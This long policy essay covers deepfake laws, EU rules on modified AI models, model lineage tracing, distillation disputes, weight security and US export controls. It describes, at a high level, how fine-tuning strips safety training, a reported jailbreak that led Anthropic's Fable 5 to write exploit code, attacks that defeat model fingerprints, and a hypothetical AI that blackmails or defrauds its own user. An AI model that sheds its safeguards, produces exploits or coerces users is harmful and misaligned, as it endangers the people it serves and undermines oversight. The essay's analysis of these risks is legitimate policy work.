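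Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that well-publicised cases may have an effect beyond the individual defendants, because they make punishment seem more likely. They also recommend high statutory penalties and several independent enforcers, such as a government agency and private claimants. Nagin's evidence suggests that adding enforcers would deter more harmful conduct than raising penalties.

Violations of the removal duty are much easier to detect than anonymous publication. A victim knows when the 48 hours end and can see whether the image is still there. FTC guidance (2026) suggests platforms give each request a tracking number, which would provide evidence of a missed deadline. The platform usually has a known owner and money to pay a fine. But a victim can request removal only after finding the image, and by then other people may have saved it.

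### Why courts blocked election-deepfake laws

A 2024 California law prohibited the malicious distribution of certain deceptive election material, including realistic fakes that could harm a candidate's reputation or chances. It allowed parody only if labeled in text at least as large as any other text in the video. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement using an imitation of her voice, challenged the law. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked most of it.

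The law restricted speech based on its content, so California had to show that the law was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. The judge accepted fair elections as such an interest but found the law far too broad. Critics can answer a false video with more speech, and a candidate can already sue for defamation. The required label would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video, leaving no room for the joke. The judge left in place a more modest requirement to disclose manipulation in audio-only recordings.

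Hawaii's law likewise restricted deceptive media about candidates in election years unless it carried a disclaimer. The satirical website The Babylon Bee challenged the law, and a federal judge blocked it in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* in January 2026. Curl and Rozenshtein explain that both courts thought the laws' broad scope could discourage protected speech such as parody and satire. Comedians would risk a penalty if officials failed to recognise a joke.

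A narrower election law would have a better chance in court. The Supreme Court has indicated that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A ban on knowingly giving a false polling date would be easier to defend than a ban on making a candidate look foolish, because the date is easy to check and the lie can cause someone to miss the vote. Requiring a short, legible disclosure on paid campaign advertisements would also be safer than requiring a large label on everyone's videos, since courts have long accepted disclosure rules for such advertisements.

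The TAKE IT DOWN Act's offence has several of these features. It covers only realistic images, requires harm or an intent to harm, and excludes matters of public concern, so it would not cover an obviously fake cartoon of a naked president. The supreme courts of Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota have upheld state laws against publishing real intimate images without consent, which suggests that the offence could survive a challenge. The removal duty is more vulnerable to challenge because it lacks most of these limits.

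Even for the most harmful material, it matters which act the law forbids. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals panel found that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse images at home if they depict no real child. The defendant still faced charges for producing and distributing such material.

Rules on the tools themselves raise further problems. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota law that prohibits "nudification" technology. Mike Masnick condemned nudify apps in Techdirt but called the law much too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Minnesota has a reasonable motive for acting before an image is made, since a prosecution does little for a victim whose classmates have already seen it. A narrower ban could cover services designed or advertised for making fake nude images of real people without their consent, and leave general image editors alone.

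### How rules on use can burden developers

Rules on the use of AI can also harm developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such rules can discourage businesses from adopting AI, which reduces demand for the models. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered in early 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and businesses that use AI, except small ones, to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other important matters.

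Its definition of a decision was so wide that it might have covered advertising a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, or using a language model to draft the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such rules to push choices about AI up to senior managers, even though ordinary employees often find the best uses of a new technology by experimenting.

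This objection is strong against compliance duties on automated decisions but much weaker against a ban on fraud or sexual deepfakes, which an honest company can obey without an impact assessment. A vague ban can still deter legitimate work. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that fear of liability could stop journalists from probing models for bias, artists from reworking existing images, and small firms from automating tasks. Clear definitions and a requirement to prove intent reduce that risk, though the intent requirement also makes convictions harder.

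### Harms that punishment cannot prevent

Conduct rules work best when the offender is identifiable, within reach of a court and afraid of being caught. A fraudster abroad may be out of reach because their country will not extradite them. An offender with $50,000 who causes $1 billion in damage by disabling a hospital network could pay for only 0.005% of it. The same money would cover the harm from many smaller crimes, so the size of the possible damage matters as much as the offender's wealth.

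Criminal law can sometimes apply before any harm occurs. US law already prohibits developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, and attempting or conspiring to do so, so police who learn of a plot can make arrests before anyone falls ill. But they have to learn of it first, so these offences cannot replace checks by developers and laboratory suppliers.

Conduct rules are also unsuited to dangers that arise from the model itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of an advanced AI system that blackmails or defrauds its own user. The user probably could not have detected the tendency beforehand, because it developed during training. A law against blackmail would apply to a person who told the system to make the threat. If nobody did, preventing the next case depends on how the developer trains, tests and monitors the model.

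## Who is responsible for a model after someone else has changed it?

Several organisations may have trained the same model, which makes it harder to say who should have prevented a fault in it. Suppose a software company downloads an open-weight model, trains it further on medical questions and publishes the result. A second company combines that version with another model and sells the combination to clinics. If the product gives dangerous advice, the cause could lie in any of the earlier models or in how the second company combined them. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act itself does not settle who must comply after a change like this.

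### How developers make one model from another

| Technique | What the modifier does | Extra computation | Trace of the parent in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on new examples | Usually a tiny share of the original training | Usually strong, because most weights change only slightly |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models | Almost none | Usually strong, from each parent |
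| Compression | Stores each weight less precisely, or removes some weights | Little, unless retraining follows | Usually strong |
| Distillation | Trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" | Can be very large | None, if the student started from new random weights |

The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights. A weight of 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4 in the merged model. This works best when both models descend from the same original, because their corresponding weights then have similar functions. Compression makes a model cheaper to run by reducing the memory its weights take up.

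*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research showing that people who modify a model can undo its safety training at fairly low cost while keeping most of its abilities. They can also weaken its safeguards by accident. For example, fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

Other changes make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques that developers apply after the main training run. Most of these techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

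Williams and colleagues found few verified cases of harm from modified models, partly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. Oxford researchers found stronger evidence in 2025, when they counted nearly 35,000 models for imitating real people, most of them adapted from general image models.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU AI Act mentions that people can fine-tune general-purpose models into new ones, but doesn't specify when this makes them providers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) treat a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative threshold for such a change is that it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

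The European Commission (2025) made the threshold relative so that it would treat large and small models alike. Its guidelines estimate the training compute of many language models as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. If the modifier retrains all the weights, P stays the same, so the comparison depends only on the amounts of data.

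For example, training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A modifier would have to train it on more than 5 trillion further tokens to cross the threshold. A company that fine-tuned it on 50 million tokens of customer conversations would use 0.0003% as much compute as the original training.

A modifier often doesn't know how much compute the original developer used. If it cannot reasonably be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, a fallback applies:

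- If the original model poses systemic risk, the line is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

The fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would normally be 3 × 10^24, but it falls to 3.3 × 10^22, about a ninetieth of that, if the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure. This penalises modifiers for the original developer's secrecy, although many can avoid the problem by making an estimate. The guidelines accept estimates with a 30% error margin, so a modifier that honestly reports using 28% of the original compute might have used 36%, which is above the one-third threshold.

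Many summaries of the rule still give figures from a draft that the AI Office (2025) released for consultation in April 2025. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the draft with the final version. The draft proposed 10^22 FLOP as the sign of a general-purpose model, a tenth of the final figure.

The draft contained a second test for systemic risk, which Hacker and Holweg supported in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. A modifier would have become a provider if its work took the combined compute past 10^25 FLOP for the first time. If the original model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier added 2 × 10^24, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, and the draft would have given the modifier systemic-risk duties. Under the final criterion, the modifier would not be a provider at all, because it added only 22% of the original compute.

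### What a modifier has to do

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes to the model, which it adds to the existing documentation. Its copyright policy and training-data summary cover only the data it used. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint an authorised representative, unless the open-source exemption applies.

The duties are much heavier if the original model posed systemic risk. The guidelines then presume that the modified model does too, so the modifier takes on all the extra duties for such models, including testing. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks. A modifier can limit its paperwork to its own changes, but it can hardly test for dangerous abilities without testing the whole model.

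The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". For now, the thousands of businesses that fine-tune models can use it mainly to confirm that they are not providers of those models.

### Three difficult cases

| Change | Extra compute as a share of the original | Over the one-third line? |
|---|---|---|
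| A company fine-tunes a 10^25 FLOP model with 10^22 FLOP | 0.1% | No |
| Three companies in turn each add 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a 10^25 FLOP model | 20% each, 60% in total | No single company is |
| A company averages two models that other developers trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each | Almost 0%, or 100% if the second model's training counts | Unclear |

The fine-tune in the first row would take a hundred H100 chips about three days at 40% of full speed, which is enough training to change the model's behaviour considerably. The company could repeat the work more than 300 times before reaching the threshold. The threshold is only an indication, so the Commission could still argue that a 0.1% modification had significantly changed the model's systemic risk. But it has given modifiers little reason to expect this, and in its summary of the guidelines it describes the threshold as if it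 were the whole test.

In the second row, the final model has had 60% more training than the original. The guidelines do not explain how to add up the work of successive modifiers. If each company compares its own work with the version it received, the shares fall from 20% to about 17% and then 14%. The Commission could look at the final model as a whole, but it would then have to explain why the last company should answer for the other two companies' changes. Treating the work as a single modification would be easier to justify if the three companies were secretly working together.

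A different gap is that merging two models below the systemic-risk threshold can produce one above it with almost no new computation. Averaging two models with 100 billion weights each takes fewer than 10^12 operations, which a single H100 can do in a fraction of a second. An annex to the guidelines requires anyone estimating a merged model's cumulative compute to include the compute used to train the original models. The merged model in the table therefore has a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold even though neither parent was.

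The guidelines do not make clear whether the second model's training also counts as compute "used for the modification". If it does, the company that merged the models is the provider of a model with systemic risk. If not, the company has added almost no compute, and there may be no provider with a duty to test the merged model. Counting it fits the purpose of the rule better but could be harsh on hobbyists. For example, someone who merged two fine-tuned versions of the same model might have to count the original's training twice.

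When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through an API, the original developer keeps the weights and runs the training. Under the guidelines, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding which of them is the modifier, but this is decided case by case. The answer matters because further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle and does not create a new model.

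According to *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), the original developer of a model released before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, but it is unclear what someone who substantially modifies such a model must do in the meantime.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company that stays below the threshold has a good argument against a fine.

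### Could the law measure behaviour instead?

Compute is a poor measure of what a modification does. Fine-tuning a model on a small collection of hate speech may make it much more harmful, while training it on a vast archive of weather reports may not. Hacker and Holweg point out that nobody might have to test the hate-speech model for safety. The original provider did not make the change, the modifier's compute is below the one-third threshold, and a chatbot is not normally a high-risk system.

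One proposal would keep the threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured check for serious risks that the modification could cause. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the threshold or if the check revealed a major risk. Under this test, a company that trained a model on well-chosen industrial data would usually have no new duties, but one that used data with a known bias might have some.

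Hacker and Holweg's approach would cover more of the dangerous changes, but each modifier would have to judge its own work. A careless company might not look very hard, and a small one might not know what to look for. Both could at least calculate whether they had crossed the threshold.

Regulators could also compare how the original and modified models behave. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes comparing either their abilities across many kinds of task or their answers to individual questions. Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that overall scores hide. If both models answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, they could have anywhere from 60 to 80 correct answers in common.

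Testing every modified model this way would be expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest using cheaper measures, such as the amount of data or compute, once experiments have shown how well these predict changes in behaviour. They do not say how much change makes a new model, because they regard that as a legal and political decision. They also doubt that developers will soon be able to calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model. This weakens the case for having the original developer approve a safe range of modifications.

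### The separate rule for high-risk systems

Article 25 of the EU AI Act deals with changes to AI systems, and it has no compute threshold. A distributor, importer, deployer or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
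- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

A modification is "substantial" if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues explain that this definition does not suit general-purpose models because they have no single intended purpose and do not go through the same assessment.

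Changing a system's purpose may require no technical work. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to do a first screening of a few job applicants. They conclude that the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if someone checks the results by hand. By contrast, a tool that looks for discriminatory wording in job advertisements would not be high-risk under the Commission's draft guidance, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

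The two rules can therefore give very different results. A company that adds 30% to a model's training for use in a general chatbot may have no duties as a model provider. Another company that sells the chatbot for ranking job applicants takes on all the duties of a high-risk provider, even if it changes no weights. The chatbot's original provider is then no longer responsible for that system under the Act. It must normally give the new provider the information that provider needs, but not if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses beforehand.

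Article 25 will matter more from December 2027, when the postponed duties for most high-risk systems begin. Mayer Brown explains that systems already in use by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer may therefore have a reason not to update an old hiring tool, even if the update would make it fairer.

The boundary between the two rules is still uncertain, as rebranding shows. Hacker and Holweg would apply the trademark rule to models by analogy, which would make a firm offering its staff "PromptCompany-GPT" a model provider. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sold a chatbot platform based on GPT-4 under its own name. The company concluded that it was not a model provider, because it had changed only the instructions and the documents the model could consult. Its view seems closer to the Commission's, since it had neither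 developed GPT-4 nor commissioned its development.

### Regulate the original developer, the modifier or neither?

Lawmakers outside the EU do not have to copy the one-third rule. Williams and colleagues compare three approaches, which a government could also combine.

The first option is to put duties directly on modifiers. A regulator could then act against the company that removed a safeguard, without waiting for the original developer to act. But there are a great many modifiers. When Williams and colleagues wrote, Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many apparently modified versions of others. Modifiers range from students to multinationals, and some know too little about the original model to tell whether they have made it more dangerous.

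Alternatively, the law could require original developers to prepare for modifications. A developer could check who is fine-tuning its hosted model, block certain training data, and allow for later improvements when judging whether a model is safe. For example, if a model scores just below a dangerous level in tests, the developer could treat it as dangerous because a cheap modification might raise it to that level.

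Regulating original developers affects far fewer companies, many of which already take some of the steps the law would require, but it works poorly for open-weight models. A developer that fears punishment for other people's changes may also forbid useful ones. And if the law bound only original developers, a company could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the parent was not allowed to do.

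The third approach is to add no new duties and rely on voluntary guidance and the existing law of negligence, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. This puts little burden on people who make harmless changes. But an injured person may be unable to prove that the modification caused the harm, and a court case comes too late to prevent a disaster.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for everyone, binding duties for original developers, and close monitoring of modifiers to see whether they need binding rules too. If they do, the rules would apply only to someone who modifies a model that the law already regulates and who either:

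- deliberately or knowingly makes a significant change to its safeguards, or
- has other reasons to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk.

Such a modifier would have to register with the authorities and show that the risk remained acceptable. It could do this by adding new safeguards or by using the model only in a restricted environment.

This proposal addresses the danger better than a compute threshold, because removing safeguards may take very little computation. It would also give regulators a clear case against someone who published a model with its safeguards removed, even if no one had misused it yet. Criminals would not register, but failing to register would itself be a violation that officials could prove.

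The proposal is weaker against accidents. A company that damages a model's safeguards without noticing has not acted knowingly, and it may have had no reason to suspect a problem. Original developers could reduce this gap by publishing a short set of safety tests with each model. A company that modified the model could then check whether it still refused dangerous requests, and would find it harder to claim it had taken reasonable care if it skipped the tests.

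### How to trace a model's lineage

All these rules depend on knowing which model the modifier started from. The easiest evidence to obtain is the model card, a description that the uploader publishes with the files. It often names the parent model, but it helps to trace only those modifiers who are honest about the parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used such records to study family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. It found that model cards tend to get shorter from parent to descendant, and that descendants often carry more permissive licences than the parents' licences allowed.

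Comparing two models' weights can indicate whether one was derived from the other. Training starts from random numbers, so models trained independently have unrelated weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, which leaves most of the original pattern in place. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test based on this. The test makes many copies of one model with its internal units in a different order, which does not affect what the model computes, and checks whether the real model resembles the suspected relative more closely than the copies do. If the two models had been trained independently, the real one would have a one in a thousand chance of beating all of 999 copies.

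The researchers compared all 210 possible pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Each model appears in many pairs, however, so these are not 210 independent trials. Someone could also defeat this version of the test by reordering a model's units before publishing a copy. A second version first works out which units in the two models correspond. It still worked when the researchers disguised a model or retrained some of its layers, but it lacks the first version's mathematical guarantee about its error rate.

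An investigator who can only send questions to a model can compare its answers with those of the suspected parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tested whether a model agreed with the suspected parent more often than unrelated models did, using over 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. The test found 80–90% of the descendants, and 90–95% of the models it identified as descendants were in fact descendants.

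Of the models identified as descendants, 5–10% were not. That error rate is acceptable for choosing models to investigate but not for imposing a fine, and it could be higher in a collection with few true descendants. The models tested were much smaller than today's leading ones, and extensive further training could make a descendant harder to recognise.

A developer can plant fingerprints in its model by training it to give particular odd answers to secret questions. If another company's model gives the same answer to one of these questions, it is probably a copy. One match could be chance, but 20 would be very hard to explain that way. Nasery and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 fingerprints in a model with 8 billion weights without noticeably reducing its abilities.

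Fingerprinting can fail because whoever runs the copy can interfere with its answers. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and colleagues (2025) got around all ten of the recent fingerprinting methods they attacked, while keeping the models useful to ordinary customers. Fingerprints may therefore catch a company that copies a model carelessly, but failing to find one does not show that a model is original.

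Comparing weights would provide the best legal evidence. US federal judges deciding whether to admit expert evidence consider, among other things, whether researchers have tested and published the method and whether it has a known error rate. The first test by Zhu and colleagues fits these criteria well, and the other side's expert could repeat it. But it requires both sets of weights, so if a model is hosted, a court would first have to order the company to hand over the weights. The output test could help persuade a judge to order this.

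Even a perfect match on the weight test would show only that two models are related. Investigators would also need release dates or training records to establish which came first. The test does not measure how much compute the modifier used, so the AI Office could prove that one model descended from another and still not know whether the modifier had crossed the one-third threshold.

### Why distillation is the hardest case

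A distilled model may have learned much of what it can do from another model without containing any of that model's weights. If its training started from new random weights, anyone who compares the two models' weights will correctly conclude that the weights are unrelated. Similar answers are weak evidence of distillation, because the web now contains a lot of text written by popular models, and any developer who collects web pages will train on some of it.

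*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa et al., 2025) tried to identify a student model's teacher from a list of candidates. Matching short sequences of words was unreliable. Patterns in the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech worked better, because students tended to copy their teacher's sentence structures. But the method chooses among known candidates, so it cannot rule out a teacher investigators have not considered. Identification would be even harder if the student had several teachers.

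Under EU law, it is easier to determine who is responsible for a distilled model than what that model's status should be. A company that trains a new student model is its provider in the ordinary way, whichever teacher model it used. Under the guidelines, the company can leave out the compute used to train the teacher when it calculates the student's cumulative compute. It must include the compute used to generate the training examples, including discarded ones, unless the examples are publicly accessible.

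Suppose a teacher model with 500 billion weights, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, generates a trillion tokens of examples for a student model. This takes about 10^24 operations, because generating text needs roughly a third as much computation per token as training on it. If training the student takes another 5 × 10^24, the total is 6 × 10^24, which is below the systemic-risk threshold however capable the student is. A company that bought the examples through an API might be unable to calculate the total, because it may not know the teacher's size.

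Hacker and Holweg would presume that a student model distilled from a model above a threshold has similar capabilities, unless evidence shows otherwise. This would cover developers who admit to distillation, but it would also give developers a reason to hide it. Testing the student's capabilities directly avoids this problem, and the Commission can already designate a model on that basis.

The largest dispute over distillation is between the United States and China. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The White House's complaint in July had concerned only Moonshot.

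In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). They have a point, since developers everywhere use it, often to make smaller versions of their own models, and it is not illegal in itself. The US complains that Chinese companies distilled American models without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing products.

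The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders can't easily test either view, because building a strong student model also takes good engineers, other data and a great deal of computing power.

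The best evidence of unauthorised distillation probably comes from the American developers' account records. Thousands of accounts that send similar questions day and night and pay from the same source look very different from ordinary customers' accounts. Such records can show that someone collected answers on a large scale, but not that a particular company trained a particular model on them. Investigators would need the company's training data, a witness or a reliable test of the finished model to establish that.

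Breaking a developer's terms of service is mainly a breach of contract, and a contract normally binds only the customer who accepted it. A Chinese company that bought a collection of the model's answers from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms. Legislators could forbid large-scale distillation without the developer's permission, but the ban would have to be narrow enough to exempt a student who trains a small model on a few thousand answers. They would also need to protect researchers who compare models' outputs to look for bias or copied weights, because their requests can look much like distillation to the developer.

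## How can rules be enforced when weights are copied and cross borders?

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy the model exactly at almost no cost, whereas a company that distils it has to pay to train an imitation. A government's options depend on whether the developer published the weights, lost control of them, or still keeps them on its own servers.

| Situation | Example | What a government can still control |
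|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes the weights | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Downloads from hosts within its reach, use by established businesses, large-scale computing, and harmful acts |
| Someone leaks or steals the weights | Meta's LLaMA in 2023 | The same, plus the developer's security beforehand and the punishment of the thief |
| The weights stay on the developer's servers, and people abroad use the model | Anthropic's Fable 5 | Who may use the model, on what terms, and whether it runs at all, if the government has power over the developer |

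### Why nobody can recall copied weights

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and users began sharing them peer-to-peer. Meta asked websites to remove copies. Within another week a programmer had published free software that could run the smaller versions on a laptop.

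Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when a model it had given a customer for early testing appeared on Hugging Face. Its chief executive blamed an employee of the customer. He did not demand the model's removal but suggested that the uploader credit Mistral.

Even a very large model can be copied quickly. Beam, an American open-weight model, takes up 501 gigabytes. Downloading it would take about 67 minutes at one gigabit per second, or about seven minutes over a data-centre connection ten times as fast. If one person started with a copy and everyone who had one passed on another each hour, there would be 1,024 copies after ten hours. If the authorities then deleted 90% of them, copying at the same rate would replace them in less than three and a half hours. Real copying is slower and less regular because few people want such a large file, but the authorities would also be unlikely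 to find 90% of the copies.

A developer can publish a corrected version of a model, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that businesses using the old one may not switch. Unlike a car owner who wants faulty brakes fixed, someone who values a model because it answers dangerous questions will keep the faulty version.

### What security can achieve before a loss

Because copied weights can't be recalled, protecting the weights of a closed model matters more than any remedy afterwards. The chips that run the model need the weights all day, so a developer can't keep them offline. But it can limit which employees can read the files, require two people to approve any transfer, and encrypt stored copies.

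A developer can also limit how fast data leaves a data centre, as Anthropic began to do in 2025. The text a hosted model sends out takes up very little space compared with its weights. Suppose a data centre's users need two megabytes per second and the developer caps outgoing traffic at four. Stealing a 501-gigabyte model, which might take minutes without the cap, would then take almost three days even if the thief used all the spare capacity, giving security staff time to notice.

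Researchers at RAND, a think tank, described 38 kinds of attack on model weights in 2024. They thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Attackers have improved since then. With models like those that broke into Hugging Face, a criminal group may soon be able to attempt attacks that once required a team of government hackers.

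Security also depends on how many organisations hold a copy. If 100 testers each have a 1% chance of leaking the files in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. A developer can avoid most of this risk by letting testers use the model on its own servers.

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 already address the security of weights, but California's duty to report a theft applies only if the theft results in death or injury. A theft can therefore stay secret during the weeks when a warning would most help hospitals, banks and other developers. Having to report any theft of a frontier model's weights to the government within a few days would be a small burden on developers, and officials could keep the report confidential while the police investigated.

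### What a government can do after a loss

Governments have more influence over stolen weights than over published ones, because prosecutors can charge the thief with stealing trade secrets and the developer can sue anyone who knowingly sells the stolen model. A bank that ran a stolen model couldn't defend itself by pointing to a licence, as it could with a published model, and its auditors would object.

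Hosting sites can use digital fingerprints to block exact copies. To recognise compressed or otherwise altered copies, they would need the original weights from the developer for comparison. Compute providers can refuse customers running a stolen model, but only if they know about it, and confidential computing can hide the model from them.

None of this would stop a foreign government that stole a model and ran it in its own data centres. Export controls might limit how many copies it could run at once. Otherwise, the best protection is to make the model less useful for attacks. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use its own copy to find them first and warn the companies affected. Those companies still have to install the fixes, and a hospital that updates its computers once a month stays exposed for about two weeks on average after each fix appears.

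### The American export category for weights

Export law can require a licence before weights leave the country. Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if governments apply them at the right choke points. A published file is a poor choke point because anyone can copy it. The sale of chips is a better one, as is a private transfer of unpublished weights, which involves an identifiable sender and buyer.

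In January 2025, the Biden administration targeted private transfers of model weights by creating an export category for them, 4E091, in its AI Diffusion Rule. The category covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). In the rule, the administration also warned American cloud companies to be careful when training an advanced model for a foreign company's American subsidiary and then handing over the weights.

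The export controls exempted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises this exemption for leaving most open-source development outside the controls. The exemption also meant that a developer might have needed a licence to send a model to one company abroad, but not to post it online for everyone, including that company.

However, the exemption has a principled basis, since US export rules generally do not cover published software and information, partly to protect free speech. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who was downloading them, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

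The category was never tested in practice. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told officials not to enforce it. The category stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips formally removed it, according to Morrison Foerster.

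### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

By then the same administration had controlled access to a model in a different way. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on June 12 requiring a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use Fable or a second model. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

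Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. An internet address shows only roughly where someone is. The order covered a British engineer visiting Boston but not an American living in London, so blocking foreign addresses would not have satisfied it. It also took effect immediately, leaving no time to collect identity documents from Fable's users. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide.

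The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described it as serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work and said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass revealed only minor, already known flaws, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases.

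Anthropic later tested eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own small model Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same exploit. Foreign hackers who wanted help with that task therefore lost nothing when Fable went offline. The test does not show how dangerous a better bypass would have been, and Anthropic accepts that it probably can't make any model completely resistant to bypasses.

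On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, and the model was available worldwide again on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

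In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody argues that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but the government also obtained a stronger filter and a promise of early access, so officials could reasonably think the order had worked as pressure.

One letter shut down a model worldwide in an evening, which no government could do to a model whose weights are public. The letter was much less effective at separating foreigners from Americans. An order to block particular countries, or to serve only customers whose identity Anthropic had checked, would have been easier to comply with.

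### Is access to a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but that this one was unprecedented in its breadth. The letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied to people from every foreign country.

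Export law covers sending technology abroad and also "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national there. Giving a French engineer in California a copy of Fable's weights would probably count. It is much less clear whether letting the engineer put questions to Fable would count, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to think that access to Fable is not an export. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. And deemed exports exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct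 the source code from it.

The government's best reply is that access makes distillation possible, and so may eventually transfer the technology. The Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, where the possibility of laborious extraction does not count as a release. This comparison may understate the problem, because the government already blames distillation for much of China's progress. But distillation takes a huge number of requests, so it would justify limiting accounts that behave suspiciously but not banning a Portuguese student who asks ten questions a week.

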